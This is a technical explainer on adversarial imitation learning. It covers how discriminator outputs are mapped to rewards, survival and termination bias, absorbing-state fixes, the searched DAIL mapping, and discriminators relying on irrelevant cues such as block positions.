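# How adversarial discriminators fail as reward signals in reinforcement learning

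## How a discriminator is turned into a reward

Adversarial imitation learning trains a model by reinforcement learning when nobody can write down the reward but examples of good behaviour exist. Two neural networks train side by side. One, the policy, produces behaviour, such as a robot's movements or a language model's answers. The other, the discriminator, is a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from the examples or from the policy, and its estimate becomes the policy's reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, borrowing the two-network arrangement that *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) had used to generate images. The method can work very well, but it has a reputation for instability, and much of the trouble comes from the nature of this reward.

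### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its total reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that chess has an obvious reward: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no obvious reward, but people can demonstrate these tasks far more easily than they can write a formula that scores how well they are done.

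Demonstrations are examples of expert behaviour. For a robot, a demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, usually with the actions taken in them. For a language model, it is a prompt with a reference answer. The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them by supervised learning. But this trains the policy only on situations the expert met, so its small errors lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it trains the policy on the situations its own behaviour leads to, but it needs a reward.

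Most of the systems discussed here learn by policy gradient. The policy samples some behaviour, the reward scores it, and the update changes the log-probability of each sampled action in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better the result was than some baseline. Actions with a negative advantage become less likely. The policy receives only the score, which doesn't show how to change the behaviour to improve it. In an image generator, the gradient can pass from the discriminator back through the image into the generator. It cannot pass back through sampled words, or through a physics simulator whose equations the algorithm cannot differentiate. The policy therefore learns only from differences in score among the behaviours it tried.

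Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), the dominant algorithm for training language models on tasks with checkable answers according to Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, makes this dependence on differences explicit. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and takes the group's average as the baseline:

advantage of answer i = r_i − average(r_1, …, r_G)

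The usual version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in the group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update. The division also means that a trivial difference in reward can produce a full-sized update. If half the answers score 0.51 and half score 0.49, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues dropped the division in their runs because they found that it introduced bias.

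### One round of training

Ho and Ermon's algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the pairs of state and action that it passes through.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, using these pairs and pairs from the demonstrations, so that it separates the two sets better.
3. Score the policy's pairs with the updated discriminator. Each action gets credit for the scores that follow it as well as its own, since a good move may pay off only later.
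4. Update the policy with a policy-gradient step. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which caps how far the policy can move at once, so that noise in the gradient estimate does not throw it off course.

In the next round, the discriminator trains against the changed policy's behaviour. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) divides the scoring into two steps. The discriminator estimates a ratio, and a formula called the reward mapping converts that ratio into a reward. The choice of mapping affects training considerably. For now we use the simplest mapping, in which the reward is the discriminator's output D.

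In symbols, the two networks share one objective, which the discriminator's updates push up and the policy's updates push down:

min over policies, max over D: E_demo[log D(x)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(x))]

Here x is one item of behaviour (a state-action pair, or a prompt with its answer), E_demo averages over the demonstrations, and E_policy averages over the policy's samples. D(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is high when x looks like a demonstration. Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels. Their D is high for the policy's samples, and log D is a cost for the policy to minimise. Anyone who combines a formula from one paper with code from another should first check which labels each uses, because the wrong sign rewards the policy for being easy to tell apart from the expert. Ho and Ermon's objective also has a term that favours randomness in the policy, but they used it on only one of their nine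 tasks.

Those nine tasks were simulated control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. On the humanoid, the method matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while plain copying never passed 60% of the expert's performance. The method needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the simulator, about as many steps as the expert policies had needed to learn from the true reward.

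### The ideal discriminator

To see what the reward measures, hold the policy fixed and ask which D maximises the objective. Take a single behaviour x. Write a for its frequency in the demonstrations, p_demo(x), and b for its frequency in the policy's output, p_policy(x). The part of the objective that involves x is

a log D + b log(1 − D)

Its derivative with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D). Setting this to zero gives a(1 − D) = bD, and so D = a/(a + b). The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. Since D can take a separate value for every x, the same solution holds everywhere:

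D*(x) = p_demo(x) / (p_demo(x) + p_policy(x))

The optimal discriminator is D* = p_demo/(p_demo + p_policy), where p_demo and p_policy are the frequencies of a behaviour in the demonstrations and in the policy's runs. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this as their first proposition, and *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) writes out the calculus line by line. Rearranging the formula gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_demo/p_policy. This is the density ratio, or how many times as often the behaviour appears in the demonstrations as in the policy's runs. In a task with many steps, p_demo and p_policy count how often each state-action pair comes up over a whole run, with later visits weighted less.

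Substituting D* into the objective gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus log 4. This divergence measures how far apart the distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible policy against an ideal discriminator therefore reproduces the demonstrations' distribution exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to this solution if both networks have unlimited capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and the policy updates are small enough. Real training meets none of these conditions reliably. For example, the discriminator in Ho and Ermon's algorithm takes only one gradient step per round, on a finite sample.

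### A worked example

Suppose there are only two behaviours, A and B. A makes up 90% of the demonstrations and B 10%, while the untrained policy chooses each half the time. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.643 for A and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167 for B. If these outputs are the rewards, a GRPO group with five of each behaviour has an average reward of 0.405. Before any division by the standard deviation, each A has an advantage of +0.238 and each B has −0.238, so the update makes A more likely. The table shows what happens if the discriminator remains ideal as the policy changes.

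| Policy's share of A | D* for A | D* for B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.643 | 0.167 | A |
| 80% | 0.529 | 0.333 | A |
| 90% | 0.500 | 0.500 | neither |
| 95% | 0.486 | 0.667 | B |

If the two scores in the first row stayed fixed, as they would in a frozen reward model, the best policy would always choose A. No fixed pair of scores can single out a 90/10 mixture, because either one behaviour scores higher and the policy should always choose it, or the two tie and every mixture does equally well. The policy reaches 90/10 only because the scores change as the discriminator is retrained. A's advantage disappears as the policy approaches 90/10, and B scores higher once the policy chooses A too often. The method therefore depends on retraining, and if the discriminator lags behind the policy, the policy overshoots the target.

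### What the reward measures

B is the same behaviour in every row, yet its reward rises from 0.167 to 0.667, because the score describes a gap between the demonstrations and the current policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states that the ideal discriminator's log-odds equal the log of the density ratio, which is not a reward, and that recovering the expert's reward from it requires further assumptions. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, D* is 0.5 for everything. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) makes the same observation about a discriminator trained to optimality. The reward is then the same for A, B and anything else that both the policy and the demonstrations produce.

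Reward curves therefore need careful reading. Against an ideal discriminator, the policy's average D cannot exceed 0.5 on any task, and it reaches 0.5 only when the match is perfect. An average well above 0.5 suggests that the discriminator has not kept up with the policy. An average of 0.5 is ambiguous, because either the match is perfect or the discriminator is too weak to detect a difference.

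The formula for D* does not include the quality of an answer. An answer that is better than every demonstration but unlike any of them has p_demo = 0, so it gets D* = 0. The policy is also rewarded for a bad habit common in the demonstrations until it shows that habit as often as they do. The reward reflects quality only to the extent that the demonstrations are good and the discriminator can detect what makes them good.

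### Where such rewards are in use

Robot motion is the older application. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) compares its non-adversarial method with the widely used adversarial method Adversarial Motion Priors on simulated humanoids that walk and perform martial arts. Demonstrations of this kind often record only the body's positions, because performers cannot report which muscles they used, so the discriminator scores transitions from one state to the next without the actions.

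Since 2025 researchers have also trained language models this way, including on tasks that lack a verifier (a program that can check an answer exactly). Cai and colleagues used one language model both as the policy that answers questions and as a critic, their name for the discriminator, which reasons in writing before it picks out the expert's answer. GPT-5 preferred their 7-billion-parameter model's poems to published ones in 25% of comparisons, against 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues kept a verifier where one existed and multiplied its pass-or-fail result by D, so a bug fix earned a high reward only if it passed its tests and resembled a human programmer's fix.

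The two projects got different results when they trained with a discriminator and no verifier. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the bug fixes stayed small and human-looking but accuracy did not improve, and on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown it barely changed. On another version of Countdown, Cai and colleagues reached 54.4% accuracy without a verifier in training, close to the 57.7% they got with one. The most likely reason is that Cai and colleagues' critic can work through the sum before judging an answer, while Damani and colleagues' discriminator, a classification layer on top of a language model, gives its score immediately. When Cai and colleagues removed the reasoning step on harder mathematics, their critic stopped distinguishing between answers at all. The models, starting points and demonstrations also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

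Cai and colleagues' critic remained useful after training. It chose among 16 candidate answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy on the harder problems from 41.6% to 53.6%. This is consistent with the theory, because the policy had not matched the experts and there was still a difference to detect.

### Names for the failures

From here on, "reward collapse" means the loss of useful differences between the rewards that the policy's samples receive. Its best-known cause is saturation, when the discriminator is almost certain about every sample. Diwan and colleagues note that a perfect discriminator gives all the policy's behaviour low values, so the rewards become zero or constant. This follows from the formula for D*, because if none of the policy's behaviours occur in the demonstrations, the density ratio is zero for all of them, including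 those that come close. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered the problem early in training, when the generator's output is poor and easy to reject. Rewards are also flat when the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly, so flat rewards alone can't be used to distinguish success from failure.

Papers use "reward collapse" in several other senses. In some work on reward models trained from human rankings, it means that a model's scores have the same spread on every prompt, whether or not the prompt has one right answer. Elsewhere it means any sudden drop in a reward curve, or even a policy that has stopped working.

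Policy collapse is a sharp fall in the policy's performance or variety of behaviour during training, regardless of its scores. Diwan and colleagues show a humanoid trained with Adversarial Motion Priors to walk in a given style. Its gait had deteriorated at 16 million training samples, although the policy did learn the task with enough training. A loss of variety, in which the policy reproduces only a few of the kinds of behaviour in the demonstrations, is usually called mode collapse. A policy that always chose A in the example above would be a small case of it. Reward collapse need not cause policy collapse, since a flat reward may leave a competent policy unchanged. A policy can also lose its variety while following large, clear differences in reward.

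A reward surface is the reward as a function of behaviour. On a smooth surface, similar behaviours earn similar rewards, and a slightly better attempt scores slightly higher. A surface can be noisy in several ways. It may be jagged, so that tiny changes in behaviour swing the reward, or it may shift from round to round as the discriminator retrains. Diwan and colleagues illustrate both with an agent navigating an L-shaped maze. The scoring itself can also be random. In the first design that Cai and colleagues tried, the critic judged one answer at a time, and the policy earned 1 or 0 depending on the verdict. As the policy nears the expert, such a critic can only guess, so the reward becomes random and the resulting advantages, about plus or minus a half, carry no information. They saw this variance in training and switched to a critic that compares the policy's answer with the expert's and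 can declare a tie.

A local optimum is a behaviour that scores better than all small changes to it but worse than some distant behaviour. For example, a humanoid that has learned to stand still falls and loses reward when it leans forward, so every small step towards walking lowers its reward even though walking would score far higher. The rewards may differ clearly and consistently here, and those differences keep the policy from changing. Diwan and colleagues list both convergence to local optima and fluctuating policies as results of adversarial training. On a plot of performance, a policy stuck at a local optimum looks much like one whose reward has gone flat. A sharper discriminator might help when a weak one has missed real differences, but it could leave a policy at a local optimum stuck.

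## Choosing the formula that converts the discriminator's output into reward

Researchers have proposed at least six formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward. All six use the same estimate of the density ratio, but the choice of formula affects how noisy the reward is and can determine whether the policy finishes its task.

### Six mappings

The formulas are easier to compare in terms of the log-odds, ℓ = log(D/(1 − D)), which is the classifier network's output before the final sigmoid converts it to a probability. For an ideal discriminator, ℓ equals the log of the ratio of the demonstrations' density to the policy's. It is positive for behaviour that is more common in the demonstrations than in the policy, and negative for behaviour that is less common.

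| Mapping | Reward | Sign | Bounds | Reward at D = 0.5 | Divergence with an ideal discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (AIRL) | log D − log(1 − D) = ℓ | either | none | 0 | reverse KL |
| Softplus (GAIL) | −log(1 − D) = log(1 + e^ℓ) | positive | above 0, no upper limit | 0.693 | Jensen–Shannon |
| Negative variant | log D = −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | negative | below 0, no lower limit | −0.693 | one with no common name |
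| Forward-KL (FAIRL) | −ℓ · e^ℓ | positive if D < 0.5, negative if D > 0.5 | at most 0.368, no lower limit | 0 | forward KL |
| Square root | √(D/(1 − D)) = e^(ℓ/2) | positive | above 0, no upper limit | 1 | squared Hellinger |
| Plain probability | D | positive | between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | Vincze–Le Cam |

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is Ho and Ermon's method, and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) came soon after it. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) introduced FAIRL, a version of AIRL. A method's name doesn't reliably identify its reward formula. For example, the FAIRL paper gives GAIL's reward as log D, the negative variant in the table.

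The divergences in the last column all measure the gap between two distributions by averaging a function of the density ratio, and all are zero when the distributions match. A policy trained on a given mapping minimises the divergence in its row, provided that the discriminator is ideal and all episodes have the same length. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out the second condition in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. For softplus, Damani and colleagues list only one half of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which describes the average reward after substituting the ideal D, but a policy update that holds D fixed follows the slope of the whole divergence.

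The two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences penalize different mistakes. Reverse KL averages log(p_policy/p_demo) over what the policy does, so it grows very large if the policy does things the experts never do, but it only lightly penalizes leaving out some of what they do. Forward KL averages log(p_demo/p_policy) over the demonstrations, so it penalizes omissions heavily. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues that imitating either route is enough in many tasks. It finds that GAIL and supervised copying often interpolate between the options, which here would mean steering into the obstacle, and it recommends reverse KL. But a policy trained on reverse KL may drop some of the options, which is a poor result if the aim is to write varied stories.

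FAIRL's reward is the only one in the table that does not always rise with D. It peaks at D = 0.27, then falls, and is negative above 0.5. In the earlier example with two behaviours, A makes up 90% of the demonstrations and the untrained policy chooses A and B equally often. The density ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the FAIRL reward is −1.06 for A and +0.32 for B, and the update makes the policy choose A less often. If the policy chooses A more than 90% of the time, FAIRL pushes it further towards A. The policy therefore moves away from the 90/10 mixture on both sides. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that the expected reward is proportional to minus the forward KL, but that identity lets the scores change with the policy, whereas a policy-gradient step treats them as fixed.

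This may partly explain why FAIRL did so badly in Orsini and colleagues' experiments. They trained more than 120,000 agents with randomly chosen settings, found FAIRL much worse than the log-ratio, softplus and the negative variant, and left it out of their main experiment. They attribute its poor performance to the huge rewards that the exponential term produces. Clipping large rewards helped FAIRL considerably and made little difference to the other mappings, which supports this explanation.

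### The case for plain D

Damani and colleagues chose the last row of the table because of the way they combined the discriminator with a verifier. An answer that passes the verifier earns g(D), where g is the mapping, and an answer that fails earns 0. The average reward is therefore

(share of answers that pass) × (average g(D) among those that pass)

The paper's appendix works out the second factor for four of the mappings. For the log-ratio, this factor is minus the reverse KL divergence, which is never above zero, so a higher pass rate makes the total worse unless the match is already perfect. For example, a correct bug fix with D = 0.3 earns log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and a broken one earns 0, so the update favours the broken one. With a verifier that gives broken answers a reward of 0, the mapping has to be positive.

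They also wanted a limit on how much one answer can earn. An answer with D = 0.999 earns 0.999 under plain D, 6.9 under softplus and 31.6 under the square root. One such answer can dominate an update, so unbounded rewards make the gradient estimate vary more from batch to batch. Only plain D is both positive and bounded. Its average over the policy's answers is ½ − Δ/4, where

Δ = Σ (p_demo − p_policy)² / (p_demo + p_policy)

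is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which runs from 0 to 2. In the example with A and B, the untrained policy's average D of 0.405 corresponds to Δ = 0.381.

This argument comes from the formulas. Damani and colleagues used plain D in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much worse another mapping would have been. The reward also needs to be positive only because failed answers receive zero. If there is no verifier and each complete answer gets one score, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing because GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it doesn't matter whether the rewards are positive or negative.

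### Reward bias

In control tasks, the simulator stops when a robot reaches its goal or falls over, which amounts to a reward of 0 for every later step. If every step before the end earns a positive reward, the policy gains by delaying the end, which is called survival bias. If every step earns a negative reward, the policy gains by ending the episode quickly, which is called termination bias. Both can occur no matter how good the discriminator is.

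The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analysed it with an oracle in place of the discriminator. Let the oracle pay 1 for each action that the expert would take and 0 for any other, with a discount factor of 0.99, so that each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less. An expert that reaches the goal in ten steps earns

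1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^9 = (1 − 0.99^10)/(1 − 0.99) = 9.56

Another policy takes one expert action, steps back, and repeats this forever. It earns 1 on every other step:

1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + … = 1/(1 − 0.99^2) = 50.3

The loop's total reward passes the expert's on its 21st step. In Jena and colleagues' version, the policy follows the expert until the last step and then dithers. This earns more reward than finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618, however long the path. Orsini and colleagues found that discount factors between 0.97 and 0.99 worked well on all their tasks, so ordinary training is well within the range where looping earns more reward.

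A real discriminator, unlike the oracle, would score the looping lower. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this may not be enough to prevent it. The paper's example has three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert visits them in order. The policy goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 0 for the step back and D = 0.5 for the move to the middle, which makes up half of both the expert's steps and the policy's. The move to the goal gets D = 2/3 because it is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the policy's. The softplus rewards are then 0, 0.69 and 1.10 (the paper's numbers are smaller because it uses base-10 logarithms). With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44.

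Retraining changes these scores but does not remove the bias. Even when the policy matches the expert exactly, softplus gives a reward of 0.693 at every step, so the policy can still gain by prolonging the episode. The policy maximises total reward, which depends on the number of steps as well as the average reward per step, and the divergence in the table governs only the average.

The negative variant has the opposite problem. If the policy matches the expert on the ten-step task, it receives a reward of −0.693 per step and a return of −6.63 for reaching the goal. If it can also end the episode immediately by walking into lava, and D is 0.1 for that action, the return is −2.30. Walking into lava gives the higher return until D for that action falls below about 0.0013.

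Reward bias can also make a useless reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything. Softplus converts that output into a constant reward of 0.693 per step, which contains no information from the demonstrations. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained by copying the demonstrations. Reports of success on tasks with variable episode lengths should include the same control, because some of the success may come from the sign of the reward.

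The reward's sign can differ even between programs that implement the same algorithm. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built two tiny tasks to detect this. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two of the three GAIL implementations they tested matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. The third succeeded on the −1 task and failed on the +1 task. Running both tasks takes little computing time and shows whether a codebase's reward favors long or short episodes before anyone starts a long training run.

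### Two early repairs

In 2018, Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning the reward that follows the end of an episode instead of implicitly setting it to zero. Their method adds an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves.

1. Append the absorbing state to every demonstration and every policy run that reached a real ending. Runs that a time limit cut short don't get one.
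2. Mark it with an extra input to the networks, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. All the other inputs are 0 in that state.
3. Let the discriminator score the absorbing state like any other.
4. Count those scores, discounted, as part of the return from the last real step.

A constant reward then adds the same total to every episode, regardless of when it ends. A looping policy also loses its advantage. Unlike the looping policy, the expert reaches the absorbing state, so the discriminator scores that state highly and finishing becomes valuable. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With softplus and no absorbing state, the policy failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the absorbing state it learned quickly. They also tried adding the absorbing state's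 value, γr/(1 − γ), to the last step, where γ is the discount factor and r the state's reward, but this was much less stable.

Jena and colleagues objected in 2020 that this repair uses the same absorbing state whether the policy opened the right door or the wrong one. At a discount factor of 0.99, that state's rewards can carry up to 99 times the weight of a single step. The repair also requires access to the environment's code. They proposed using the log-ratio mapping, which can be positive or negative and which they called a neutral reward. With an oracle that gives +1 for expert actions and −1 for others, the endless loop has a discounted return of 1/(1 + 0.99) = 0.50, compared with 9.56 for the expert.

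The table gives the share of runs that completed the task with each formula on five small grid worlds. In the last three, an episode can end in failure as well as success.

| Task | Softplus | Negative variant | Constant log 0.5 | Absorbing state | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal in an empty room | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
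| Open the red door out of four | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Open the red door, then the blue | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Reach a goal without touching lava | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Softplus clearly fails. It is less certain that the log-ratio outperforms the negative variant, because each figure comes from three training runs with 20 trials each, and on the red-door task the two differ by only about two trials out of 60. The absorbing-state results come from Jena and colleagues' own version of the method, which uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original.

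The argument for calling the log-ratio neutral also has a gap. Once the policy matches the expert, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of 0, not +1. Before that, the average reward is minus the reverse KL, which is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that the log-ratio is mostly negative early in training, when the untrained policy is easy to recognise, and that policies then learn to end episodes early. This tendency is helpful on goal-reaching tasks, but not on tasks where the policy should survive.

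Results from Chirra and colleagues suggest that this constant offset can matter more than the divergence. They tested a square-root mapping with 1 subtracted. It corresponds to the same divergence as the square root in the table, but it is negative for anything the policy does more often than the expert. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, policies trained with it scored between 0.82 and 1.49 on five simulated robots with fixed-length episodes. On two arcade games where a mistake ends the episode, they scored about −0.01 and −0.02, no better than random. Those policies most likely learned to lose quickly to avoid collecting more negative reward.

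### Comparing mappings without the bias

Orsini and colleagues measured how much of each mapping's performance came from reward bias. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot tasks, varying the mapping along with dozens of other settings. Five of the tasks have variable-length episodes in which lasting longer goes with doing better. On these tasks, softplus did much better than the other mappings without an absorbing state, but lost this advantage when the researchers added one.

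With the absorbing state in place, the ranking depended on where the demonstrations came from. The log-ratio did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained policy, and the negative variant was only marginally worse. Softplus did best with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because a policy cannot exactly match human behaviour on these tasks. For instance, the human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, while the policy always had to run for 200 steps. Reverse KL gives an infinite penalty for visiting a state that the expert never visits, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded and keeps the penalty finite, even though the softplus reward itself is unbounded. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so the result is only a reason to try both mappings on human data.

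For a new control task, the evidence favours adding an absorbing state and starting with the log-ratio, or with softplus if the demonstrators are human. If only some endings count as success, it is worth checking how episodes end, because the absorbing state cannot distinguish successful endings from failed ones.

### A mapping found by search

Chirra and colleagues (ICLR 2026) searched for a formula by trial and error. They dropped the requirement that it correspond to a divergence and judged each candidate by the policy it produced.

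1. Start with four mappings from the table (log-ratio, softplus, the negative variant and FAIRL), each written as a short Python function of ℓ.
2. Train policies with each function and measure how far their behaviour ends up from the expert's. The measure was the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting that would turn one set of samples into the other.
3. Show a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, two of the functions with their scores and ask it to write a better one.
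4. Keep the ten best functions, old or new, and repeat.

They ran ten generations of 20 candidates each on SpaceInvaders from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 16 random seeds per candidate. The search took three hours. The winner was

r = 0.5 · D · (tanh ℓ + 1)

which can also be written as D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). It is always positive and stays between 0 and 1. They named the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning, or DAIL. On SpaceInvaders it cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with softplus, the best of the four starting mappings.

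A function chosen by a search on one game might work well only on that game. Chirra and colleagues therefore tested DAIL on two more MinAtar games, Asterix and Breakout, and on five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 seeds. On the two games, DAIL beat all four starting mappings on every summary measure. On the robots, it had the best mean, but its median was slightly below the log-ratio's, and the log-ratio did better on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. DAIL also beat softplus on SpaceInvaders when the researchers changed the reinforcement learning algorithm.

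DAIL's advantage over softplus depends on how the discriminator is regularised. The main tests used a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator from changing its output too sharply. With this penalty, DAIL averaged 0.85 over the three games and softplus averaged 0.73. Without such regularisation, softplus did better, averaging 0.85 to DAIL's 0.80. DAIL scored higher in three of the five settings tested. Changing only the mapping in an existing system therefore may not improve it.

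### Why softplus gives a noisier reward

Chirra and colleagues offer an explanation for DAIL's results based on the log-ratios that occur in training. On SpaceInvaders, most of the state-action pairs that the policy visited had a log density ratio between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching down to about −2. They associate the end of the tail with near-random behaviour. Most of the useful distinctions are therefore between −1 and 0, so a good mapping should be steep there and flat below −1. The table shows the rewards that three mappings give at these points.

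| Log density ratio | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| Plain D | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.250 |

Near-random behaviour earns 18% as much as perfectly matched behaviour under softplus, 24% under plain D, and less than 1% under DAIL. The slope of the mapping also matters, because it multiplies any error in the discriminator's log-odds before that error reaches the policy. As the log-odds fall from −0.5 to −2, the slope falls by a factor of about 3 under softplus and about 35 under DAIL. Random differences in the scores of bad actions therefore still change the reward noticeably under softplus, but have almost no effect under DAIL.

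Chirra and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With DAIL, entropy fell nearly to the level of a policy trained on the simulator's true reward, while with softplus it stayed higher. They take this as a sign that DAIL's reward is clearer. Low entropy alone would be weak evidence, since a policy that has settled on one bad behavior also has low entropy, but DAIL's policies also scored well.

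They also split DAIL into its two factors and trained with each one separately on SpaceInvaders. The full formula did best, 0.5 · (tanh ℓ + 1) came second, and plain D came last. This order matches how strongly each mapping suppresses rewards for near-random behaviour. However, the search had selected the full formula from 200 candidates on this same game, so its win there is not surprising. Two other searches are more persuasive evidence. One, also on SpaceInvaders, produced functions of similar shape, and the other, on Breakout, found DAIL's formula again, multiplied by two, among its five best.

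DAIL still has survival bias. It gives a reward of 0.25 per step to a policy that matches the expert, so the looping argument applies to it as it does to softplus. Chirra and colleagues' tests would not have exposed this problem, because they fixed the episode length for the robots, and in the MinAtar games a longer episode generally means better play. The games also favour DAIL over the log-ratio and the negative variant for a reason unrelated to noise. Those two formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourage the policy to lose early. The comparison with softplus is fairer because both rewards are always positive.

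Plain D, which Damani and colleagues recommend, thus came last in Chirra and colleagues' three-way test. The two results are compatible because Damani and colleagues' verifier already gives failed answers zero reward, which removes much of the low-quality behaviour that plain D would otherwise reward. Each answer also gets only one score, so the model can't earn more by prolonging an episode. Chirra and colleagues had no verifier and scored every step. DAIL is positive and bounded, so it would meet both of Damani and colleagues' requirements, and it would be reasonable to try on a language model if near-random answers are earning too much reward.

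## Choosing what the discriminator sees and how large it is

A reward mapping can only rescale differences that the discriminator detects. The discriminator can use any difference that separates demonstrations from the policy's output, and the easiest one to detect often has nothing to do with the task. In published experiments, discriminators have relied on answer length, punctuation and the positions of irrelevant objects. The designer can influence which differences the discriminator uses by choosing which parts of the behaviour it receives and how large and well trained its starting model is.

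### Why the easiest cue wins

Suppose the discriminator's input has two independent parts. Part t matters to the task, such as whether a robot has lifted a block. Part s does not, such as the colour of the robot's gripper. The log-odds of an ideal discriminator are then a sum:

ℓ = log(p_demo(t)/p_policy(t)) + log(p_demo(s)/p_policy(s))

The classification objective does not favour the first term over the second. As the policy improves, the first term approaches zero because the policy lifts the block about as often as the expert does. The second term stays the same unless the policy changes s.

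The policy can sometimes change the feature that the discriminator uses to tell its outputs from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations are longer than the policy's answers, the policy gets more reward for writing longer answers. Once the lengths match, the discriminator has to use another difference. But if a robot's gripper is a different color from the one in the demonstrations, the robot cannot repaint it, so the color lowers the score of everything the robot does.

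Suppose such a cue subtracts 5 from the log-odds of every policy sample, and the task term is 0 for a good attempt and −2 for a bad one. Without the cue, the softplus mapping gives rewards of 0.693 and 0.127, a difference of 0.566. With the cue, the rewards are 0.0067 and 0.0009, and the difference is about a hundred times smaller. The log-ratio mapping would keep the difference at 2, but only if the discriminator had still learned the task term accurately. That is unlikely, because the derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to ℓ is −D, so a policy sample with D = 0.007 affects the discriminator's weights only about 1% as strongly as one with D = 0.5. Once the discriminator can classify samples by colour alone, it learns little from whether the robot lifted the block.

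### Irrelevant blocks on a robot's table

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that a discriminator can rely on details irrelevant to the task. They trained simulated robot arms using camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. When the task was to lift a red block, the policy's best average reward with an ordinary discriminator was about 165 out of 200. That reward fell to about 30 when the researchers added a blue and a green block that played no part in the task. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognise a demonstration regardless of what the arm did.

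Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers started the policy's training episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations, the policy did much better. They also collected 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified human behaviour as the policy's. Anyone with a few spare demonstrations can run this second check.

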